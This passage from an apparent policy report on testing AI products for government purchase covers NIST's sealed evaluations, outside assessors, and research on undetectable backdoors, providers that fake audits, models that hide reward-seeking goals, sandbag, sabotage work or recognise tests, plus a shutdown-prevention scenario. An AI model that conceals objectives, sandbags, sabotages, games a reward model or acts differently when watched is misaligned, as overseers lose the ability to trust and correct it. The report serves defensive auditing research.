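Face matching is unusually easy to test in this way. Two photos either show the same person or don't, and identity records usually supply the answer. The software can run without a network connection, and it stays the same until the customer installs an upgrade. A general-purpose assistant has none of these advantages. Someone or something has to judge its written answers, the product may depend on a search index and filters that run in the vendor's data center, and the developer may be unwilling to hand over a copy of the model. The mail-sorting tool is easy to score, but the agency would still have to persuade the vendor to let the model run elsewhere.

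### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began extending sealed testing to other kinds of AI. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on data that their developers can't obtain. According to a road map from NIST (2026), organizations can take part by submitting either a model or an unpublished dataset with an accompanying task. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests.

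It started with three tasks, all using images. The models read measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), check whether software has correctly identified genetic variants, and decide whether video frames show a public safety emergency. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the quantum dot task, 10,000 for the genetic variant task and 3,000 for the video task.

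In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for a single unnamed example model. Its average error rate on the genetics test was 56%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin. That result would be useful to a laboratory considering buying the model for genetics, but few agencies do any of the three tasks tested.

An agency whose work does match one should still read how NIST calculates the score. In the emergency test, the specification from NIST (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes that 1% of scenes contain one. Lower scores are better, and the formula reduces to:

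score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A system that never raises the alarm misses every emergency and scores 1. A system that catches every emergency but raises a false alarm in one quiet scene out of 1,000 scores 1.98, which is worse. A fire department might well take the opposite view and treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. If it considered a miss 20 times as bad, the multiplier would fall from 1,980 to 4.95 and the second system would score about 0.005, far better than the first. The ranking could therefore be wrong for the buyer even if the test data were perfectly sealed.

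Any agency can see AITE's results because NIST publishes them, along with the model's name and the uncertainty in each score. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and says a result is not an endorsement.

An agency might get more out of AITE by supplying data. The benefits agency could offer NIST a sealed set of letters and learn how leading models sort them, without running the test itself. But NIST will accept very few new tests at first and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add. It can test only models that developers submit or that are openly available, which may not include a vendor's finished product with its own instructions and filters. The agency would also need to settle privacy questions before sending any letters. NIST says it will protect submitted data as controlled unclassified information,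 a category that covers much sensitive government material, but the road map lists sufficient security for such data among its aims for the finished program.

### The government's agreements with developers

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much closer access to the most advanced models. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and have renegotiated them, Insurance Journal reports. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

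These evaluations concern national security. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through an interagency task force.

An ordinary agency gets little from these tests. NIST announced no way for a buyer to request the results, and it may be unable to release classified ones. The results would also describe a model without its usual safeguards, tested for dangers unrelated to lost appeals. Buyers may not know which developers have volunteered for government testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency has taken a key role in a newer voluntary program, but its deputy director did not say which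 companies were participating.

A vendor may still mention a CAISI evaluation in its bid. The agency should ask which release the center tested and what it tested for. If the agency doesn't have the results, it should grade any claim based on them as asserted. The center's separate agreement with GSA on testing in USAi is more likely to help with a purchase.

In *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, Data & Society objects that laboratory tests of a few "frontier" models are too narrow, and quotes CAISI's own view that monitoring after deployment is crucial. It also complains that a proposed working group on oversight would reportedly include only government and industry, leaving out independent researchers and the people AI affects. CAISI could fairly answer that it designed these evaluations to find security threats, but that focus leaves most civilian purchases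 without an outside tester.

### Accredited outside assessors

Private laboratories could run the tests if a public body accredited them after checking their competence and could withdraw the accreditation. The independent reviewer that OMB requires for impact assessments is not a substitute for such a laboratory, because the reviewer works for the agency and does not have to test anything.

The best argument for outside assessors comes from cybersecurity. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own security. In 2019, auditors examined nine of them and found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024). The department then proposed inspecting suppliers before awarding contracts. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden and to the use of third-party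 auditors, and the department cut the number of vendors needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

Schoemaker recommends outside auditors for AI because the government lacks the staff and skills to check every supplier itself. The auditors would support the assessment, while officials would keep the final decision. A laboratory could also spread the cost of one careful test over many agencies, and a developer might show the laboratory, under a confidentiality agreement, material that it would never show a customer.

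The Defense Department estimated that a cybersecurity self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. To limit the cost, Schoemaker proposes requiring audits only for riskier systems, and OMB's high-impact category already provides a rough dividing line. AI assessments could cost more than cybersecurity ones, because a developer may replace a hosted model several times a year and each replacement could make the last certificate obsolete.

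An assessor also needs criteria. A security auditor can check whether a company has put a listed control in place, but the AI RMF doesn't define what counts as a pass. Schoemaker says that NIST would have to revise the framework or write a new standard to create mandatory requirements. Until then, two competent laboratories could test the same product and disagree about whether it was good enough. For a single purchase, the agency can avoid this problem by telling the laboratory how much risk the agency will tolerate and asking only whether the product stays within that limit.

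An assessor's independence depends heavily on who pays. A vendor that chooses and pays its assessor can switch to another after a bad report, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. If each agency pays instead, large agencies will duplicate each other's tests while small ones go without. NIST's face evaluations avoid both problems because taxpayers fund them, but NIST cannot test every product the government buys.

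As a compromise, the vendor could pay a fixed fee in advance, while the agency chooses the laboratory and receives the full report at the same time as the vendor. This would prevent the vendor from choosing a lenient laboratory or withholding the results. Laboratories would still depend on the industry for much of their income, so the agency should have its own staff rerun a sample of the cases. It should also require the laboratory to test the system on sealed documents from the agency's own mail, because results on other documents may not show how the system would perform on the agency's work.

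## What mathematical results say about testing by query alone

Sealed documents and independent laboratories make a query test more trustworthy, but they don't let queries reveal more. Computer scientists have proved several limits on what queries can reveal, and some hold no matter how many queries the tester sends. Each theorem rests on assumptions, and for a buyer the most important question is whether the theorem assumes that someone is cheating.

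### A limit that applies to honest vendors

A model can pass a fair test and still fail in use because the test contained too few of the cases that cause trouble. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then driven only in a snowy region.

Suppose the benefits agency tests its mail-sorting model on 1,000 of last year's documents. A certain form made up one document in 10,000 that year, but a change in the law will make it 30% of the mail. Imagine two models, one that always sorts this form correctly and one that never does. On everything else, they are identical and make no mistakes. Nine times in ten, the test won't contain the form at all, so the agency can't tell which model it has. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the future error rate from such a test must,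 for at least one of the two models, be wrong by an average of at least:

(0.30 ÷ 4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.068, or about 7 percentage points.

Nobody in this example is dishonest. If the agency knows the change is coming, it can easily solve the problem by testing a batch of the forms. The limit matters when nobody knows which rare cases will become common.

Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers, as red-teamers do. If one in 10,000 inputs triggers a fault and those inputs follow no pattern, 1,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of triggering it, however the tester chooses them. Accidental faults often have a pattern, but someone who wanted to hide a fault would try to avoid leaving a pattern.

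### Backdoors that no efficient query test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key control a model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The model is accurate, but the company can tell a paying customer how to alter an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

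"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories) that no efficient test by query will find. Even if such a test could query both the original and the altered model, it could not find a single input on which they differ. Seeing some of the attacker's doctored inputs wouldn't help the tester create new ones.

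The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure. These codes let a computer check, for example, that a software update came from its maker. The proof also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power, since a tester with unlimited time could try every possible key.

The agency's measured error rate is still valid under this theorem, because the altered model performs as well as the original on ordinary documents. For the same reason, the test provides no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. An agency that put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000 before testing should still put it at 1 in 1,000 after a perfect score.

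For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and her coauthors show how to hide a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extend this to a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), using another kind of backdoor that makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Their method requires a fixed, random first layer, which ordinary language models don't have. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key could manipulate the model more effectively than one who had it.

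An attacker who can't control the training might slip mislabeled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through such labels can't have the same protection. If the training procedure learned the trigger from labeled examples, a defender with as many examples can rerun the procedure and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The defender could work out the triggers that were easy enough for the models to learn, and the attack failed when the trigger was too hard for the defender. The defender in this theorem has the weights and labeled examples of the trigger, but an agency limited to queries has no weights and would probably get examples only after an incident.

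### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and her coauthors also looked at ways to disable the backdoor. Further training may leave it working. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable it, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters the inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them, using only queries. The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except in a few cases, and someone has made 20 + 30 one of them. The user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then asks for the sum of the two answers. These indirect questions will probably avoid the bad cases. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

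The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers roughly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. Even then, the method can magnify small errors. In the basic version for a weighted sum of 50 inputs, the model must be within $1 of the correct answer in most cases to guarantee a corrected answer within $1,000. The method might suit a model that estimates a payment from a few figures. It wouldn't suit the mail-sorting model, because no simple formula determines whether a letter is an appeal.

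### When the provider recognizes the test

Even without a backdoor, a provider can pass a test by recognizing the agency's queries and answering them differently from everyone else's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads the regulators would have found.

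A provider can fake fairness by changing very few answers. Suppose a model approves applications from two groups at different rates, and the auditor tolerates a gap up to some limit. Godinot and his coauthors prove that the number of answers the provider must falsify is at least:

(true gap − tolerated gap) × number of test cases in the smaller group

If the test has 400 cases, half from each group, and the true gap is 11 percentage points against a limit of 10, the provider needs 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers to bring the measured gap down to the limit. Hiding a 20-point gap from an auditor who tolerates 5 points would take 30. But if the smaller group has 40 of the 400 cases, 6 would be enough.

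The auditor can look for false answers with "canaries," test cases whose true outputs it already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier through an ordinary customer account. If the provider can't recognize the canaries and falsifies 30 of the 400 answers, 50 canaries have about a 98% chance of exposing it. If it falsifies only 6, the chance falls to about 53%, but those 6 can hide just as large a gap between groups when one group is small.

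Godinot and his coauthors propose hiding the test cases from the provider. The provider might answer 2,000 cases, and the auditor would use a cryptographic method to retrieve 400 of the answers without revealing which ones. Retrieving one answer takes about a millisecond from a small database and under four seconds from an 8-gibibyte one. In their calculations for three real datasets, hiding the test cases often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheating provider.

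The fivefold increase in cases doesn't produce this gain by itself, because the provider must falsify about the same share of them. The share rises because the provider has to overcorrect in case the auditor's random draw is unfavorable. In the dataset where the smallest group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection stayed very small even with 50 canaries.

The auditor also needs to keep its answer key private. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always give answers that look both plausible and fair. With private labeled cases, the auditor can detect some of this manipulation, which is another reason to use a sealed test set.

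According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor with only one channel to the system can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness limit, so the auditor's findings apply to "the interface, not the platform." Rerunning test documents through the live service gives the agency a second channel. All these defenses assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines collusion between an auditor and the company, which could be a concern if the vendor pays the laboratory.

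### Changing the model after the test

A provider could also answer the test honestly and then replace the model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced the goal of a "manipulation-proof" audit, whose result stays roughly correct even if the provider switches to another model that gives the same answers to the test cases.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. They expect the same difficulty with the large models now in use.

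*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness a company could add after an audit. If 10,000 applicants are divided equally between two groups and half of each group is approved, the approval gap could grow from zero to 92 percentage points, even if the auditor chooses the best 400 cases to test. Agency staff would soon notice a change this extreme, because the company would be approving nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. A subtler change could go unnoticed for much longer, so the agency should keep testing with new cases after the purchase.

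### Whether anyone has to be dishonest

| Limit | Who has to be dishonest | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases that become common | Nobody | The model gives no sign of the fault on other inputs |
| Undetectable backdoors | Someone who can train or alter the model | Digital signatures are secure, and testers have realistic computing power |
| False answers during the test | The provider | It can recognize the test queries |
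| Changes after the test | The provider | The new model can fit any answers but repeats those it gave in the test |

Most procurement arguably isn't adversarial, so vendors have little reason to falsify test answers. A vendor caught doing so would risk its contracts, and it would gain little by hiding a fault that its customer will discover within a month. But the test and the live service can also differ by accident. An integrator might give the evaluation account a newer release or a higher effort setting as a courtesy, and the agency would then be testing something other than what its staff will use.

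The objection is weaker for backdoors, because the dishonest party doesn't have to be the vendor. The query-proof backdoor of 2022 works on a finished classifier and doesn't require the training data. In principle, then, an employee or intruder at any company that trains, hosts or resells the model could plant one if they can change its files. The vendor would sell the model in good faith, and its own query tests would not detect the backdoor. Someone who can only add mislabeled training data is in a weaker position, because Kaneko's theorem applies to that kind of attack.

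None of these theorems gives the probability of an attack. An agency can judge that by asking who would profit. Many people would pay to get a false tax return past a fraud-screening model, but few would pay to send a letter to the wrong queue. For a fraud-screening model, the agency should ask who can change the model's files between training and use, and whether the vendor checks them against signed hashes, which reveal only changes made after the hashes were recorded.

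### Proofs and trusted hardware

Some of these problems arise because the agency doesn't know which model produced an answer. Two technologies could tell it without revealing the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without disclosing the secret information behind it. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the model's design, the test cases, the commitment and a claimed result are public, while the weights stay private. An agency could use such a proof to confirm that the committed weights produced the claimed score. If the vendor also attached proofs to its live answers, the agency could detect a switch to another model.

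Generating the proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, generating proofs would take about 32 hours for a test of 300 documents and about 12 years on one machine for a million documents, and Llama-2-7B is small by current standards.

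Faster methods have drawbacks. The same paper proposes one whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but it examines values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole computation. The proof, at about 3.4 megabytes, also includes the weights on that path, so it reveals part of the model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets several machines share the work. Its proofs are about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for models that represent each token with up to 768 numbers, while Llama-2-7B uses 4,096.

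*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that supports DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The size of the proof and the time needed to check it don't depend on the size of the model. That keeps costs down for the customer, but an agency should also ask how long each proof takes to generate, since the vendor will probably charge for that time.

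The second technology is the trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a computer. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. In a process called remote attestation, the processor also signs a report identifying the code and data loaded there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and ARM. A trusted execution environment should need far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, because the machine runs the model normally, without proving each step.

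*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the vendor's model and the auditor's test cases into such an environment, running the test there and publishing the signed results. Users could then check that they were dealing with the model that passed. For the benefits agency, this could also solve the privacy problem in vendor-run tests, since the bidders would never see the claimants' letters. But the agency would have to trust the chip maker's attestation system and keep its list of approved code up to date.

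Neither technology proves that a model is accurate, fair or free of backdoors. A model with a backdoor would still produce valid proofs, because its answers come from the committed weights. The proof may also leave out parts of the product, such as a search index or a filter that the integrator added, unless the vendor includes them in the statement it proves.

A developer could try to prove that it trained the model honestly, but Goldwasser and colleagues explained in 2022 why this is difficult. In the backdoors they designed to survive inspection of the weights, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those too. The approach is also better suited to a customer that specifies the training procedure and pays someone else to run it. An agency that buys a finished model relies on the developer to design the procedure, so it has no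 specification of its own to check the proof against.

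## Experiments that compare testers with and without inside access

The theorems show what queries can miss in principle. To study how much relying on queries alone limits testers in practice, researchers have hidden faults in models and given testers different kinds of access. The results are relevant to a dispute that began in 2024 between Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and Cen and Alur, who argue that it is the one kind of access every informative audit needs.

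### The dispute

An AI system accepts so many inputs that testers can try only a tiny share of them. They have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that the results depend on those guesses. Testers limited to queries also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. When they find a fault, they learn little about its cause, so the developer may train the model on the bad examples without fixing the cause.

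Casper and his coauthors use sycophancy to illustrate why access to a model's internals is useful. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the only evidence the auditor can gather that it doesn't is conversations in which it didn't. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. Detecting no difference would be stronger evidence than those conversations that the model won't pander to either group.

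Cen and Alur argue that the same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who has read all of it still doesn't know how the finished product behaves. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. Queries also expose few trade secrets, and the same test works on rival products and still works after a developer redesigns a model. For some questions, only outcomes matter. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring software to report selection rates by sex and race, which an auditor can estimate from outputs.

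The two sides disagree mostly about how much access an auditor should have by default. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, and they give an example of what inside information can reveal. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the formula might have questioned it much earlier.

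In 2024 much of the evidence concerned attacks on safeguards. Casper and his coauthors noted that attackers had produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model, then trying the results on the closed ones. Those models are now long out of date, and getting past a known safeguard is a different task from finding a fault that nobody has described. Later experiments measure the ability to find such faults more directly.

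### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known of these experiments is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. A reward model can give high scores for odd reasons, and a chatbot can learn to get high scores this way instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues built a chatbot that did this and concealed it.

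*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot's three stages of training. In the first, the chatbot learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend movies or include needless decimal places. In the second, it learned to act on most of these biases. The researchers left a few out to see whether the chatbot would exploit them anyway. The rebuilt version did, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model. In the third, it learned not to reveal this goal when questioned.

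Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing its objective. Their methods varied and included conversations with the chatbot, tools for reading its internals and analysis of its training data. Three teams found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

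This result fits Casper's argument for development access, but the evidence is weak. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The training data was also unusually revealing, because it included documents describing the biases that the chatbot exploited. A real developer's training data is unlikely to describe a product's faults so plainly.

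In July 2025 Anthropic repeated the audit with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Its paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second process pooled the findings of many agents. Single agents tended to stick with an early idea. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching the training data were again key to success. Anthropic had used the same audit to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high.

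Sheshadri, Gupta and their coauthors rebuilt the chatbot that December from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two special query methods that had extracted hints from the original chatbot, in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, extracted almost none from the new one. The researchers found a signal inside the model that became active when the model exploited a bias. They did not run the audit with teams, so they don't know whether the signal would have led a tester to the hidden goal.

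### When queries did better than internals

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *AuditBench*, a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one version subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, examined every version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and the researchers counted the examination as a success if any guess was right.

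| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best query tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the second-best query tool | 53.2% |
| Chat and the third-best query tool | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the internals to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

With each of the three best tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the investigator. No tool that used internals did as well overall. Those tools did not help at all with the version that praised Anthropic's researchers, which one of the query tools exposed in 15 of 16 runs.

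More access sometimes made the investigator perform worse. Tools for reading model internals produced long, noisy output that had to be filtered before the investigator could use it. The "honesty" tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

*AuditBench* is the strongest experimental evidence against assuming that inside access always helps. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the investigator never had the training data, which was the most useful resource in the hidden-objectives audit. On the versions hardest to audit, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Many agencies also couldn't use the best query tools, which need control over the raw text that reaches the model. The 35.5% in the first row is closer to what a buyer could expect from a product that offers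 only a chat window.

Query-only testing did better still when the models weren't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with these and two harmless models. An Anthropic researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing that with a 50/50 guess for each model is 1 in 32.

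The automated tester's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence did not show up in the averages or the overall summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An agency can do the same with little effort by having staff read the worst outputs in full before they look at the average.

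Testers with inside access can still fail when models hide their abilities during tests, a behavior known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging. A second team of three or four people spent 160 hours questioning the models and reading their internals, but classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

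In a second, 80-hour phase, the team could also train the models further, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Readings of the models' internals gave useful signs of deception but also false alarms, some caused by harmless quirks that the first team had added to cause confusion.

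The UK result is a reason to be wary of relying on expert judgment, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because coin tosses would classify at most one of the five models correctly about 19% of the time. Even so, it suggests that being able to train a model may help a tester more than being able to look inside it. Some hosted services let customers train models further, so an agency may be able to do this without seeing the weights.

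### Prediction models with planted flaws

Agencies also use models that calculate a score, such as a patient's risk of death, from a fixed list of facts. Queries work much better on these models. In Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, GPT-6 Astra audited small networks that predicted deaths after a type of brain hemorrhage, in a test with simulated patients. It had the networks' weights in some runs and only their predictions in others. When it also had a tool for running calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, including the 12 with only predictions.

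One of these networks was trained on records that omitted some deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated these women's risk of death. GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six runs.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a second experiment by the same researchers that month, using data from a real trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. A flaw could be a risk score that was too low for one group of patients, a risk factor that worked backward, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, which took a median of 16 minutes. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the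 reversed risk factors.

The drawback was the number of doubtful reports. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, while 15% of the total did not appear in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models. An agency using this method would have to check each report, but could do so with further queries.

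A program written for the task found all 24 flaws, also using only queries. Its developers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, but GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same three, so neither result shows how well the auditor would do with an unexpected kind of flaw.

These models had 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts, so an auditor could vary them systematically. That isn't possible with a tool that summarizes medical files, because its input could be almost any text. The models also returned a precise number for each patient, which gives an auditor much more information per query than an answer of only "approve" or "deny". An agency buying a scoring tool should therefore ask for the score itself, even if its staff will use only the final decision.

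### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test. Unlike cheating by the provider, this doesn't require any person to be dishonest. Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is no longer safe to assume.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily an AI judge could recognize automated tests of a coding assistant. They showed the judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it to identify the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 4.6% of the time when the automated tester had invented its materials, and 32.8% of the time when the tester had real instructions, tools and code.

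Real materials helped less when the scenario was implausible. In a test where a model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent the shutdown, real materials alone left the judge's error rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%.

The judge knew that one transcript in each pair was a test, which made its task easier than the one a model faces in use. Its error rates therefore do not show how often a model under test realizes it is being tested. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but it might notice without writing so. Models also suspect tests when there are none, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in about 1% of their responses to harmful requests from real users.

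It is also unclear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. More realistic tests did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, though the estimate is highly uncertain.

An agency can still work out the worst case. If a model recognizes a share *r* of the test cases and makes no errors on them, then:

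measured error rate = (1 − *r*) × true error rate

If the true rate is 2% and the model recognizes 90% of the cases, the agency will measure 0.2%, or about two errors in 1,000 documents instead of 20. Adding more cases of the same kind only makes the wrong figure more precise.

Agencies can run more realistic tests than laboratories can. The benefits agency can test its mail-sorting model on real letters, sent through the same service and with the same instructions as live mail. Its invented letters and stress inputs are easier to tell apart from live mail, so good results on those deserve less trust than bad ones. Some faults will appear only in real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behavior that may not emerge in controlled tests. A passed test therefore gives an agency reason to start using a system while continuing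 to check its work.

### How far the experiments apply to a purchase

In most of these experiments, the testers had to discover what, if anything, was wrong with a model. The benefits agency, by contrast, mainly wants to know how often its model misfiles appeals, and it can measure that by running enough letters through the service. Inside access matters more for faults that the agency hasn't thought of or that someone has hidden.

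Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like that used in *AuditBench* changes a small, readable part of a model. A natural fault might be spread more widely. On the other hand, the researchers trained their models to resist questioning, which few vendors have reason to do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools for explaining models, warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers implanted a behavior, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

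The trials were also few and similar. *AuditBench*, the rebuilt chatbot and the sandbagging experiment all used Llama 3.3 70B, so a peculiarity of that model could have affected all three. The human testers were specialists. The researcher who caught the saboteurs does similar work on Anthropic's own models before release, and the UK team spent 240 hours on five models. A procurement office with two data scientists and a month to choose among four bidders is unlikely to match them.

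The safest conclusion for an agency is that queries can be enough to test a scoring tool with a short list of inputs, and can expose serious misbehavior that isn't hidden. Both queries and tools that read a model's internals are much less reliable at finding hidden faults.

### Whether agencies could use inside access

Few agencies employ people who can interpret a model's internals, so a right to inspect the weights might go unused. Cen and Alur note that auditors have limited money and expertise, and that auditing a model by querying it doesn't necessarily require technical proficiency. The experiments support this point. If readings of the internals misled a specialist team at the UK institute, they would probably mislead a benefits office too.

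But the objection applies mainly to the weights. Training records and internal test reports can be useful to people who have never built a model. An examiner who knows that a third of the agency's mail is handwritten can ask whether the developer trained or tested the model on handwriting, and can understand the answer. Searching the training data was among the most useful methods in the hidden-objectives audits, and many more officials know how to search data than how to analyze weights.

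An agency could also have a laboratory do the testing for it. Better AI investigators may eventually reduce the need for specialists, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools. But in *AuditBench*, the AI investigator ignored one of the useful query tools in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

### Supervised access at the developer's site

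Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to ease developers' fear of leaks. One technical safeguard is to let auditors analyze the model remotely without being able to copy its weights. Another is for auditors to write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one.

One physical safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which financial auditors already follow. Casper and his coauthors argue that these measures could make leaks by auditors about as unlikely as leaks by employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

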